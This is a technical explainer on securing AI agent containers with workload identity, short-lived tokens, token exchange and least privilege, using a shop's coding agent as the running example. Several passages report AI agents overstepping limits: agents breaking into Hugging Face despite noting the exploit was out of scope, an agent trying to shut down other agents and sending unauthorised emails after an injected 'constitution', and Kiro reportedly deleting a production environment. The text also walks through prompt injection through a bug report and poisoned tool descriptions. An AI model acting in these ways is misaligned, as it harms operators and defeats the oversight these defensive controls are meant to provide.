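# Machine identities, least privilege and automatic termination of AI agent containers

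## Agents, containers and credentials: the background

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting the model choose and call tools until it finishes a task. The agent needs credentials, which are the keys, certificates or tokens that software uses to prove its identity to services such as databases and code hosts. Anyone who takes over the agent can also use its credentials. Three controls limit the damage. A machine identity gives each agent its own verifiable name, separate from any person's account. Least privilege restricts that identity to what the task needs. Automatic termination stops the agent's container, the packaged process in which it runs, when it sits idle or behaves suspiciously.

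The ideas behind these controls are decades older than language models. Engineers designed the controls for ordinary programs and human administrators, and agents strain them because they resemble neither. Someone can learn what an ordinary program will do by reading its code beforehand, but reading an agent's code doesn't give that assurance. An agent also can't be relied on to tell an order from text that happens to contain one, which a human administrator can usually do.

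### A coding agent in a pod

A company that runs an online shop might use a coding agent to fix bugs in its order service. The agent reads the code repository, queries a database of orders to reproduce a fault, and opens change requests, which are proposed edits that an engineer reviews before merging. It runs on Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system that starts containers and places them across many machines. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, lists software development among the possible uses for a demonstration of agent identity.

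Suppose an engineer asks the agent why refunds come out wrong on orders in two currencies. The program around the model sends it the question and a list of tools. The model answers with a structured request, such as one to open a certain file. The program carries out the request and adds the file's text to the model's context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next answer. The model then outputs a request to query the database and receives the rows. Its later requests are to make an edit, run a test and, finally, open a change request. The model only produces text throughout. For the query, an ordinary program turns that text into a call, attaches a credential and sends the call to the database.

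*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) identifies three features of this loop that matter for security. Whatever a tool returns goes back into the context and can influence which tool the agent chooses next. The agent chooses tools and arguments while it runs, so nobody can review the sequence in advance. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, so a single planted sentence can persist beyond the session in which the agent read it.

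The agent's container has its own files and its own limits on memory and processor time. From the inside it looks like a separate computer, but by default all containers on a machine share the host kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request for a file or a network connection. Podala Narasimha notes that one flaw in that kernel is enough for code to escape. A sandbox is an execution environment with stronger isolation. gVisor handles the container's requests in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program, while Kata Containers gives each pod a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The slowdown seems acceptable for agents. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026), an account of nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company, puts gVisor's overhead at 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for an answer from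 the model. Sequential file reads slow down by 20 to 40 percent.

A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes schedules and holds one or more containers. *Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source agent platform that runs the agent's process in the pod's main container and each tool server, the program that offers the agent a tool, in its own container in the same pod. The containers have separate files and process trees and share only the loopback interface, the internal address that programs on one machine use to communicate. The agent therefore cannot see a database password in the tool server's container, but it can send the tool server any query that the server accepts.

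This kind of isolation keeps hostile code away from the host and neighbouring containers, but it doesn't stop a query that leaves the pod over a permitted connection with a valid credential. For our coding agent, such a query is the more direct route to the company's data.

### Credentials, and two habits worth replacing

When a query arrives, the database has to determine who sent it and what the sender may do. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, distinguish authentication, which verifies the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorisation, which grants a party access to certain information. In the example, authentication establishes that the request comes from the coding agent, and authorisation lets that agent read the table of orders but not the table of customers' addresses. Either can fail while the other works. A database may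 identify the agent correctly and still let it read everything, or it may enforce narrow permissions on a key that many employees have copied, so that the key no longer shows who is making the request.

The type of credential determines how long a stolen one stays useful. An API key is a fixed secret string that works until somebody revokes it. A short-lived token has an expiry time and often names the one service that should accept it. Podala Narasimha recommends both limits for agents on Kubernetes. Before issuing a token, a service can also check facts about the running container, which is called attestation. Expiry is an old idea: Saltzer and Schroeder mention passwords with an expiry date or a usage count, which shorten the useful life of a stolen password. Expiry helps against an attacker who copies a token and uses it elsewhere, but much less against one who stays inside the agent,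 because the agent can request another token.

*Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Arrakis Security, a vendor, examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems and found that 19 percent used keys or tokens that never expired and were stored in the agent's own configuration.

In many companies, several agents use the same API key. If the shop's coding agent shares a key with an agent that publishes releases and another that answers support tickets, the key needs every permission that any of the three needs, so the coding agent can publish releases too. The code host's log records one name for all of them, and the company cannot withdraw the key from one agent without stopping the rest. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects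 and executives by Postman, a company that makes tools for building APIs. Three in ten let agents log in with the same credentials as any other client. The practice is more common at better organised companies. Among those that design the API before the software around it, 43.2 percent allow it, against 23.0 percent of those that never work this way. The better organised companies also run many more agents, which may explain the gap, but the survey shows only a correlation.

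*AI Identity* (2026) points out that keys, like container images, can be copied by anyone without limit, and that the copies are cryptographically indistinguishable. Maiti found 12 API keys in a single agent's shell start-up file, including a GitHub token. A second agent kept all its credentials in a file that any process on the machine could read. *AgentKernel* (2026) attributes the problem to agents storing the credentials they use, so that whoever compromises an agent also gets its identity.

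In other cases, the agent works through a person's account. An engineer clicks "allow", typically granting access through OAuth, a standard that lets one program act on a user's account in another without learning the password. Nudge Security, a vendor that tracks AI tools in its customers' systems, often found agents with this kind of access, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026). An agent that a sales manager builds can reach whatever the manager can reach. The logs name the employee but don't show which actions were the agent's, and the agent's access may stay the same after its creator changes jobs. The permission lasts until someone revokes it. In 2025 attackers stole OAuth tokens, the credentials that carry this permission, from Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies'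 accounts at Salesforce, which hosts customer records.

In *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, a survey report for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Baron (2026) found that 43 percent of organisations run agents under shared service accounts, 31 percent run them under a human user's identity and 36 percent assign an agent a dedicated identity. These shares overlap because respondents could give several answers. Postman's figure for organisations that give every agent its own identity is about a third, while Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) puts it at 17 percent, based on a survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain. All the sponsors have an interest in the results. Baron's survey rests on 228 responses, and Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for it and helped to write the questions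 (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026). The exact share of organisations that give agents their own identities is therefore uncertain, but it is not a majority in any of these surveys.

### How an agent becomes compromised

An agent is compromised when its actions no longer serve its operator's intent. The cause can be injected instructions, malicious code, or the agent's own pursuit of a goal by unauthorised means.

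Injection works because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Suppose a stranger files a bug report with the shop and adds a line telling any assistant that reads it to copy the latest orders into the change request. The agent's job includes reading the report, and it may treat the added line as another instruction. Maiti regards this as a structural feature of language models, not a bug that someone will fix. He describes an experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which an outsider persuaded an agent to keep a "constitution" in a document that the outsider could edit. New "holidays" later appeared in the document, each with prescribed behaviour, and the agent tried to shut down other agents and sent emails that its owner had not authorised.

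Malicious code can do harm without influencing the model. When the coding agent runs the repository's tests, the tests load a library from outside the company. If an attacker has altered that library, it can read any files and credentials in the container. Attackers can also exploit the agent's tools. Most agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard under which each tool server describes its tools in plain language for the model to read. A server can pass review and later hide instructions in those descriptions.

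Sometimes an agent gets around an obstacle by means its operator never allowed, without any attacker involved. OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In reasoning that Help Net Security quotes from METR's investigation, one agent noted that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and concluded that it should continue.

### Why the boundary moves to the infrastructure

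A defender can plan for all of these cases, despite their different motives and likelihoods, by assuming that the attacker chooses the agent's next tool call and its arguments. Podala Narasimha states this assumption as "we grant the attacker the agent". The attacker can call any tool on the agent's list, with any arguments, in any order and as often as the limits permit. The agent's process is also untrusted, so the defender assumes that the attacker has every credential in its container. Outside the container, the defender still trusts Kubernetes' control software, the host kernel as far as the sandbox protects it, the service that issues identities, and the gateway and policy software that check calls.

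A security boundary checks every request in a way the requester cannot alter. If we assume that an attacker controls the model, the model cannot be a security boundary, because its training, standing instructions and refusals can no longer be relied on. For example, a shop could instruct its agent never to read customers' addresses, but this works only as long as the model follows the instruction. If the shop instead gives the agent a database account with no access to the address table, the database will reject the request whatever the model does.

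Models refuse many injected instructions, and filters catch others. Podala Narasimha concedes that these measures make misbehaviour less likely, but argues that they guarantee nothing and that an attacker can search for the cases in which they fail. The assumption of compromise concerns how much is lost when an agent is compromised rather than how often that happens, and past refusals do not help estimate that loss. We find this persuasive as a basis for design, though his paper supports it by argument and reports no measured rates of attack success. An agent with very narrow permissions will also sometimes fail at legitimate tasks. Booth and colleagues leave open how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

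The two rules for building the infrastructure come from Saltzer and Schroeder. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority".

### Reach and access governance

A list of permissions understates what a compromised agent can do. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "domain" for the objects that a party can access directly, and they illustrate indirect access with the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara has access, then whether he can change who has access, then whether he can change who may make that change, and so on. An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or call when compromised, directly or through other systems.

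The coding agent's permissions seem harmless, but it may be able to reach servers they don't include. It can read the repository and the orders and open change requests, and an engineer reviews each request. Suppose the company's build system runs the tests in every change request before the review, and holds a credential for the servers where the shop tries out new versions. Because the agent writes the tests, it can run code of its choosing on the build system and reach those servers through a credential that nobody gave it.

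Access governance is the work of deciding who or what may access which resources, recording and reviewing those decisions, and withdrawing access. In the shop, one team probably allowed the agent to open change requests and another gave the build system its credential, each for good reasons and perhaps years apart. Saltzer and Schroeder held that provisions for changing permissions matter at least as much as the permissions a system starts with. In the shop, somebody would have to look at both grants together and have the authority to withdraw one of them.

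## What a machine identity is and how a container proves it

A machine identity is a verifiable name that belongs to running software, not to a person. The shop's systems already hold several labels for the coding agent, but none can substitute for one.

The shop can replace the agent's credential every hour while the agent's identity stays the same for years. A network address identifies a place, and Kubernetes may give that address to another pod after the first is gone. Segat (2026), in *Federating Trust Perimeters*, argues that such unstable addresses are a poor basis for access control. A model's name is too broad to serve as an identity, because the coding agent and the support agent may well use the same model.

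A Kubernetes service account is a record in the cluster that gives pods an identity, but any number of pods can run under one account. According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, every namespace (a named division of the cluster) has an account called "default", and a pod gets that account if its author names no other. Two agents in one namespace can therefore share an identity because nobody specified an account for either. Podala Narasimha rules out the default account for agents and gives each agent, and each class of tool server, its own account.

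People also mean different things by "the agent". *AI Identity* distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent with its standing instructions and tools, the workload (the running process or container), and the authority that a person or company has delegated. SPIFFE and Kubernetes, which issue most of the identities discussed here, assign them to the workload.

### How SPIRE checks a container

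SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming workloads and proving those names. SPIRE is the software that most directly implements it. A SPIFFE ID has the form `spiffe://trust-domain/path`, so the coding agent's might be `spiffe://shop.example/agents/coding`. In *workload identity in a hurry*, ypeavler (2026) compares the trust domain to the country that issues an identity and the path to an identifier unique within that country. The credential that carries the name is either an X.509 certificate (a signed file that ties a name to a public key) or a JSON Web Token (a signed piece of text).

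A new container needs a credential before it can get any others. If the shop put a password in the container image, everyone with a copy of the image would have the password. SPIRE avoids the need for a built-in password by checking facts about the container that other parts of the system can confirm.

In the procedure that SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes, a central server signs credentials and a helper program runs on every node, a machine that hosts containers. SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with language models. Before anything runs, an administrator writes a registration entry on the server. The entry pairs a SPIFFE ID with selectors, the properties a process must have to receive that ID. For the coding agent, these could be its namespace, its service account and the digest of its container image, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the image.

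The host then has to prove its identity. On Amazon's cloud, the helper fetches a document Amazon issues about the virtual machine and sends it to the SPIRE server. The server checks the document with Amazon and may collect other facts about the machine, such as its tags. If the document is valid, the server gives the helper its own identity. A company with its own hardware can instead use a key held in a security chip or a join token, which is a shared secret that expires after one use.

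The server now sends the helper only the registration entries that apply to its node, so an attacker who takes over the node cannot use the helper to obtain identities meant for workloads elsewhere. The helper requests a certificate for each entry and stores the signed certificates until a workload needs them.

Finally, the coding agent's program opens a local socket, a connection point inside the machine, and requests its identity without presenting a password or key. The helper gets the caller's process number from the kernel and uses it to look up the pod, the service account and the image, partly by querying the kubelet, the program through which Kubernetes manages each node. If these details match an entry's selectors, the helper returns the certificate for that identity. Otherwise, the process gets no identity. HashiCorp, which sells software for managing secrets, counts rotation among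 SPIRE's core functions. SPIRE issues replacements as certificates age, so nobody needs to store a long-lived secret.

The selectors determine which workloads can obtain an identity. If they describe only the pod, any code running in the pod can obtain the agent's identity, including a malicious library that the agent loads while running tests. Evertrust, a vendor of certificate software, lists more specific properties that SPIRE can check, including the image digest and a hash of the program file. A digest could distinguish the agent's container from a tool server's container in the same pod, but it doesn't cover code that the agent downloads after the image is built.

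### Kubernetes' own tokens

A company that runs everything on Kubernetes can get much of this without SPIRE. The kubelet requests a JSON Web Token for each pod from the API server, which handles all changes to the cluster, and places the token in the pod as a file. The design in Kubernetes' *KEP-1205* lets the kubelet request tokens only for pods on its own node and requires each token to be bound to a pod.

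The token contains the service account's name, the names and unique IDs of the pod and the node, an expiry time and an audience. The audience is the service meant to receive the token, and any other service should reject it. For example, the shop's code host should reject a token meant for its secrets store. The token contains no image digest, so a service that receives it learns which pod is calling but has to rely on the cluster's operators to have put the right software there.

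According to Kubernetes' *Projected Volumes*, a token lasts one hour by default and must last at least ten minutes. The kubelet requests a replacement once a token has passed 80 percent of its lifetime or is more than 24 hours old. The program in the container has to reread the token file, or it will keep presenting the old token after it expires.

The tokens Kubernetes adds to pods automatically can last much longer than the one-hour figure suggests. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver* documents a setting, on by default, that extends them to as much as one year, to avoid breaking older programs that never reread the token file. In Kubernetes' own sample token, the expiry time is exactly 365 days after issue, and a second field marks the point, 3,607 seconds after issue, at which the program should have replaced the token. A user in the forum thread *Wrong "exp" date in projected serviceaccount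 token* found that requesting a lifetime of 3,607 seconds, the automatic value, produced a one-year token, while requesting 3,606 or 3,608 seconds produced a token that lasted about an hour.

Tenable, a security company, recommends in its published configuration checks that operators turn the extension off, because a stolen token could otherwise stay valid for a long time. Binding a token to its pod reduces this risk, since the API server rejects the token once the pod is gone, but a coding agent's pod may run for weeks.

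The automatic token also goes to more containers than it needs to. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* explains that Kubernetes adds it to every container in the pod, so a tool server and the agent beside it receive the same identity. The token's audience is the API server, which the shop's coding agent has no reason to call. It makes more sense to turn off the automatic token and request a separate, short-lived token for each service the agent uses, with that service as its only audience.

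### Cloud access without a stored key

Suppose the coding agent needs test data from storage at a cloud provider that doesn't recognize the shop's service accounts. The traditional solution is to create a cloud key and copy it into the container. Workload identity federation, which Google Cloud introduced under that name in 2021, replaces the key with a token exchange.

An administrator first registers the shop's cluster with the provider as a token issuer and decides which cloud permissions the agent's service account should have. The kubelet then gives the pod a token whose audience is the provider's token service, and the agent's program sends the token to that service. The token service fetches the cluster's public keys, verifies the signature, and returns a short-lived cloud credential, which the program presents to the storage service. Clusters are often closed to the public internet,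 so Kubernetes lets operators publish the public keys at a separate address.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer versions of this exchange. Podala Narasimha recommends it over fixed keys because the credentials expire and the provider's log records which identity used them. The shop no longer keeps a cloud key in its image or repository, where someone could copy it.

The exchange also means that access to the cluster can give someone access to the cloud account. Whoever creates a pod chooses its service account, so anyone allowed to create pods in the agent's namespace can start one under the agent's account and get the same cloud permissions. An administrator reviewing who can read the test data would have to check the cluster's permissions as well as the cloud provider's.

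### What a thief gets

Kubernetes' service-account tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. If the agent's program writes one into a log, anyone who reads the log can use it until it expires. A malicious service that receives the token can also replay it to another service that accepts the same audience. Kubernetes later added the node's name to each token to make replay harder. Its *KEP-4193* describes how an outside service can compare that name with the node making the call and reject the token if they differ. This works only if the service can independently identify the calling node.

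A certificate is safer to show to others because using it requires a private key that never crosses the network. The certificate contains the matching public key, and the caller must sign fresh data with the private key each time it opens a connection. Someone who finds the certificate in a log cannot use it to impersonate the agent, and neither can a dishonest service that the agent connects to.

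SPIRE has long issued such certificates. Kubernetes (2026) announced in August that Pod Certificates were generally available in version 1.37. Before that version, its main built-in identity was the bearer token. A pod can now receive a private key and certificate from a chosen issuer, and the kubelet renews them. In *Kubernetes Pod Certificates*, Lin (2026) suggests using the certificates where proof of the private key would strengthen a connection, but doesn't expect them to replace every token.

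A pod certificate loses this advantage if a thief can read the container's files. The kubelet writes the private key into the pod next to the certificate, so the thief can copy both and use them from another machine. A pod certificate lasts up to 24 hours by default, compared with one hour for an ordinary token, and unlike a token it isn't restricted to a single audience. The coding agent runs code that strangers may have influenced, so such theft is at least as plausible as a leaked log. A short certificate lifetime therefore still matters, and the shortest a pod's author can request is one hour.

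Teleport's *What SPIFFE Answers for Workload Identity and What It Doesn’t* says that SPIFFE leaves open the problem of binding a credential to a workload so that nobody can steal it and use it elsewhere. Teleport sells competing products, and its claim is too broad for certificates, which resist interception. But an attacker can still steal a private key if the workload can read and copy it. SPIRE's helper will also give credentials to an attacker's process inside the container if that process matches the selectors.

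### When the name and the agent come apart

The identity names a workload, while the shop usually wants to reason about an agent doing a job for somebody. The two can differ.

If two engineers each start a run of the coding agent, Kubernetes creates two pods from the same image under the same service account. Both pods match one registration entry and receive the same SPIFFE ID, unless the administrator has added a selector that separates them. Their Kubernetes tokens carry different pod numbers but the same account name. *AI Identity* says workload identity can distinguish thousands of simultaneous instances without enrolling each one. That is true for a service that reads the pod number, but a database that grants permissions by account name will give both runs the same permissions.

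The shop could create an account for each run, since Kubernetes service accounts are designed to be lightweight enough to create for a specific task. Each run would then have its own name, but that name still wouldn't identify the engineer. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) separates authenticating the agent from authenticating its user and says the user's delegation to the agent needs its own record.

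Sub-agents raise the same difficulty inside a single run. A coding agent may hand part of its work to a second model loop with different instructions, perhaps one that only reads documentation. If both loops run in the same process, the kernel can't distinguish them, and SPIRE can issue only one identity for both. The documentation reader can then query the orders database too. The shop can give the sub-agent fewer permissions by running it in its own pod, under its own account. This adds some start-up time, and the new identity doesn't record which agent created the pod or why.

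The model can also change while the identity stays the same. Most agents call a model over the network, so the model isn't in the container that SPIRE or Kubernetes checks. If the shop switches providers by editing a setting that the program reads at start-up, the image digest and the service account stay the same, and the new model gets every permission that the shop granted after testing the old one. If the model's name were written into the image, switching models would change the digest and force a new registration, but a change on the provider's side would still go undetected. Model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, don't solve this problem because, as *AI Identity* points out, a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

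The hardest case is an agent that has read a malicious bug report and begun to copy customers' orders into a change request. Its container still attests correctly, because its image, service account and process all match what the administrator registered. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, published by CNCF, which hosts the project, describes SPIRE as verifying the infrastructure under a workload and how the workload was provisioned onto it. The injection arrives after provisioning, as text in the model's context, and no selector covers that text.

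Attestation proves what software is running but not what that software will do. Stronger attestation has the same limit. Segat describes an experimental addition to SPIRE that withholds identities from a node unless a security chip confirms the node's integrity. This would catch a tampered operating system but not the injected agent, which runs on an intact one.

Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, calls the problem "trusted identity, untrusted action" and proposes checking each action as the model generates it and blocking any output that doesn't fit a formal grammar of permitted actions. The proposal has passed checks on a small mathematical model of the system but has not yet been tested on its intended hardware. Sharma concedes that if a harmful action fits the grammar, the system would execute it and log it as compliant. The coding agent's malicious change request would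 probably fit, since opening change requests is the agent's job.

If the agent has its own identity, the shop avoids the problems of a shared key even when the agent is compromised. How much the attacker can do depends on the agent's permissions. SPIFFE leaves permissions to other software, and Segat gives policy engines as an example.

### Other people's infrastructure

SPIRE requires control of the machines because its helper must run on every node. Somebody also has to maintain the servers, selectors and trust settings. HashiCorp calls these real infrastructure commitments that teams often underestimate. Aembit describes a SPIRE deployment as a multi-year engineering project that needs a dedicated team. Both companies sell alternatives or additions, so their estimates deserve some caution, but the list of parts to run comes from SPIRE's own documentation.

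Large companies have found the work worthwhile. Uber's *our journey adopting spiffe spire* is a first-hand account showing that a company with a big engineering staff can adopt SPIRE, but not that a small company should. A company with one Kubernetes cluster can use service-account tokens, pod certificates and its cloud provider's token exchange, which need far less infrastructure. Podala Narasimha adds SPIRE when identities must work across several clusters or outside Kubernetes, and that seems the right point to take on the extra work.

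Sandboxing an agent is likely to make it harder to identify. SPIRE's helper identifies a process by querying the kernel, but an agent in a small virtual machine has its own kernel, which a helper on the host can't query in the same way. Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE* describes one solution. Edera, which sells isolated environments for containers, runs a helper inside each environment, and a workload there gets no identity unless its operator explicitly grants one. This requires many more helpers than the usual one per node.

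Aembit also objects that SPIFFE doesn't solve access to outside software services, many of which accept only their own keys. If the shop's code host is one of them, even an attested agent needs a key from that host. SPIRE can still prove to the shop's own systems which agent should be allowed to use the key.

Two organisations that use SPIFFE can federate by exchanging the public keys of their trust domains, so that each can verify the other's workloads. Segat objects that this trusts a whole domain when the decision may concern one workload, and that federation must be set up in advance, which won't have happened when an agent meets an unfamiliar service. Cloud token exchange has a similar limit, because an administrator must register each outside issuer by hand. Segat still considers SPIRE the most promising starting point. He would add token exchange between domains, attestation that a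 remote party can check, and a distributed ledger (a record that the participants maintain jointly) to hold the shared keys and membership rules.

In March 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force chartered a group on workload identity across multiple systems. Teleport interprets this as an admission that SPIFFE left important gaps. According to South, OAuth works well for agents within one organisation's trust domain but may fall short across several.

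This limitation is more serious for some agents than for others. The shop's coding agent uses a handful of services that its administrators chose in advance and can register by hand. An agent that picks its suppliers while it works, or negotiates with other companies' agents, would keep encountering services that have no reason to accept its identity.

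## Separating an agent's identity from its user, its peers and its secrets

Once the coding agent has its own identity, the shop has to decide how that identity relates to the engineer who starts the agent, to the shop's other agents, and to the passwords and keys the work requires. "Decoupled" can mean separate from any of these, and each kind of separation has its own benefit.

If the agent's identity is separate from the engineer's, the shop can give the agent fewer permissions than she has and cut it off without locking her out. If each agent also has its own identity, the shop can trace and cut off each one individually, which it can't do when agents share a key. To separate the agent from the secret, the shop has another program hold the database password and use it on the agent's behalf. The model never sees the password, so injected text can't make the model copy it into a change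 request.

A company can have one kind of separation without the others. The shop could give every agent its own account and still leave each account's key in a file inside the agent's container. Or it could put one key behind a proxy that all its agents use. No agent could then leak the key, but all their requests would still reach the code host under a single identity.

### Acting as the engineer or on her behalf

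When the engineer asks why refunds come out wrong, the agent queries the order database for her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways to arrange this.

Under impersonation, the agent gets a credential that identifies the engineer, so the database can't distinguish the agent from the engineer. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the credential names both the engineer and the agent acting for her. The issuer can restrict an impersonation credential to certain actions, a short period or a single use, but the log still can't show whether the engineer or the agent deleted an order. The same problem occurs when an agent works through a person's account.

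South argues that delegation should replace impersonation for this reason. Some agents can't easily switch. An agent that clicks through web pages in the engineer's logged-in browser never requests its own token, so its actions appear to the websites only as part of her session. South lists such agents among the problems that current authorisation methods don't handle.

### How a token exchange works

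The exchange depends on an authorisation server, which issues tokens that the shop's other services accept. Suppose the engineer has logged in and the agent needs to read some orders. The program around the model sends the server a subject token, which represents the engineer, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The actor token could be the one that SPIRE or Kubernetes issued to the agent's container. The request also names the service where the agent will use the new token and the scope the token should have there.

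The server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this engineer. Her token can help with that decision, because it may contain a field called `may_act` that names who is eligible to act for her. If the server agrees, it returns a new token with contents like these:

```json
{
  "aud": "orders-database",
  "exp": 1790813100,
  "sub": "engineer@shop.example",
  "scope": "orders.read",
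  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/agents/coding" }
}
```

The outer `sub` field names the engineer as the subject, and the `act` field names the agent as the actor. The database can check both before responding and record them in its log. The token should expire soon. In one example from Jones and colleagues, it lasts a minute.

The standard leaves the shop several choices that matter if the agent is compromised. For example, the actor token is optional, and a request without one cannot produce delegation. The server would instead return a token that identifies only the engineer, so a compromised agent could keep its own name out of the log by omitting the actor token. The shop has to configure its server to refuse such requests from agents.

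The exchange also leaves the engineer's original token valid, and the agent's program still holds it. In the standard's impersonation example, the subject token is meant only for the authorisation server, so a database that checks the audience would reject it. The shop should restrict the engineer's token in the same way. Jones and colleagues warn that if the server doesn't authenticate its callers, anyone who steals a token can trade it for others. Withdrawing the engineer's token doesn't automatically cancel tokens already issued from it, so the shop would have to build that in or wait for those tokens to expire.

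A request can name several services, but the new token then carries every requested scope at every one of them. If the agent asked for "read" and "write" at both the order database and the code repository, intending to read orders and write code, it would also be asking for permission to write orders. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

### Which permissions the token should carry

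Jones and colleagues leave the extent of the new token's authority to the server's policy. A cautious policy grants only the permissions that the engineer and the agent both have, so the engineer can't pass on authority she lacks and the agent can't exceed what the shop approved for it.

Suppose the engineer is allowed to publish releases, read orders and open change requests. The coding agent is allowed to read orders, open change requests and read crash reports from every team. The intersection of their permissions is reading orders and opening change requests. The agent only needs to read orders to reproduce the refund fault, so its program requests that scope and the server issues a token for that scope alone.

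| Arrangement | What the credential allows | Beyond what the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| One shared account for the engineer and the agent | A, B, C, D | A, C, D |
| The agent uses all the engineer's permissions | A, B, C | A, C |
| The agent uses all its own permissions | B, C, D | C, D |
| Delegation, limited to the intersection | B, C | C |
| Delegation, limited to the intersection and the task | B | nothing |

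With the shared account, an attacker who takes over the agent while it investigates a refund could publish a release. With the last token in the table, the same attacker could only read orders, at least until the agent requests its next token. The program that asks for B can also ask for C, and the intersection permits it. Narrowing the token to the task therefore protects the shop from a compromised agent only if something outside the agent decides what the task needs. If the agent chooses its own scope, the attacker is limited only by the intersection.

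The rule also applies only when the agent acts for a user. When it runs every night without anyone asking, it acts on its own behalf, and only its own permissions limit it. The shop could give the nightly job a separate identity with fewer permissions. In a group chat, the agent acts for several people with different permissions, and South knows of no popular protocol that supports this. Limiting the agent to the permissions they all share would be safe, but the person with the least access would then determine what it could do for everyone else.

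### Kiro and an engineer's permissions

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025 is a useful test case for agents that borrow their users' permissions, though Amazon and the press disagree about its cause. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that relied on four people familiar with the matter. In their account, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, so they had the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need the second person's approval that AWS normally required.

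Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says the cause was a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro, by default, requests authorisation before acting.

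TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment. The press also reported a second incident, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". In March, Fortune (2026) described internal Amazon documents, seen by two other news organisations, that had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Someone at Amazon deleted that reference before the meeting the documents were for. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. These reports do not establish what Kiro did in December. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, has published a much more detailed retelling, but it quotes a prompt from the engineer that appears in neither Amazon's statement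 nor The Decoder's article.

The dispute over blame matters less to the question of identity than it seems to. Amazon says an engineer's role allowed too much, and the newspaper says Kiro had whatever permissions the engineer had. If both are right, the error in the engineer's permissions passed to Kiro without a second mistake. Under the intersection rule, the deletion would have gone ahead only if Kiro's own role had also allowed it.

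A separate role might not have prevented the outage. An agent that repairs cloud systems may have good reason to rebuild an environment, and the permissions shared by both roles would then include deletion. Amazon responded to the outage by requiring peer review for access to production systems. A reviewer can stop a destructive change that both roles permit, but only if the reviewer understands it.

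### The confused deputy

An agent's own permissions can also give its user too much access. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing information.

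Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the permission on its home directory, and couldn't specify which one to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and each user would supply another for the debugging output. A user who had no capability for the billing file couldn't direct the compiler to it.

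In the shop, an engineer who isn't allowed to read other teams' crash reports could ask the coding agent to fetch them. If the service that stores the reports checks only the agent's identity, she will get them. The intersection rule prevents this, but it would also have stopped Tymshare's compiler from recording its statistics, assuming ordinary users weren't allowed to write to that file. Agents have similar duties, such as keeping an activity log that engineers must not be able to edit. For those duties, the agent should use a token in its own name, and use the engineer's delegated token only for her requests.

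The bug report with the injected instruction to copy orders into a change request is a harder version of Hardy's problem. The engineer and the agent may both read orders and open change requests, so the intersection of their permissions allows both steps, and the token names the engineer even though the instruction came from a stranger. Capabilities wouldn't help either, because the agent already needs one to read orders and another to open change requests. To refuse the instruction, the system would have to track who wrote it, and OAuth tokens don't record that.

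### Keeping secrets out of the agent's container

*Agyn* describes an agent platform that keeps secrets away from the model by running the agent and its tools in separate containers. When a user's message calls for an agent, the platform looks up the secrets, requests a network identity for the agent and has Kubernetes create the pod. It puts each secret only into the container that needs it, usually a tool server's, and never into the one where the agent's loop runs.

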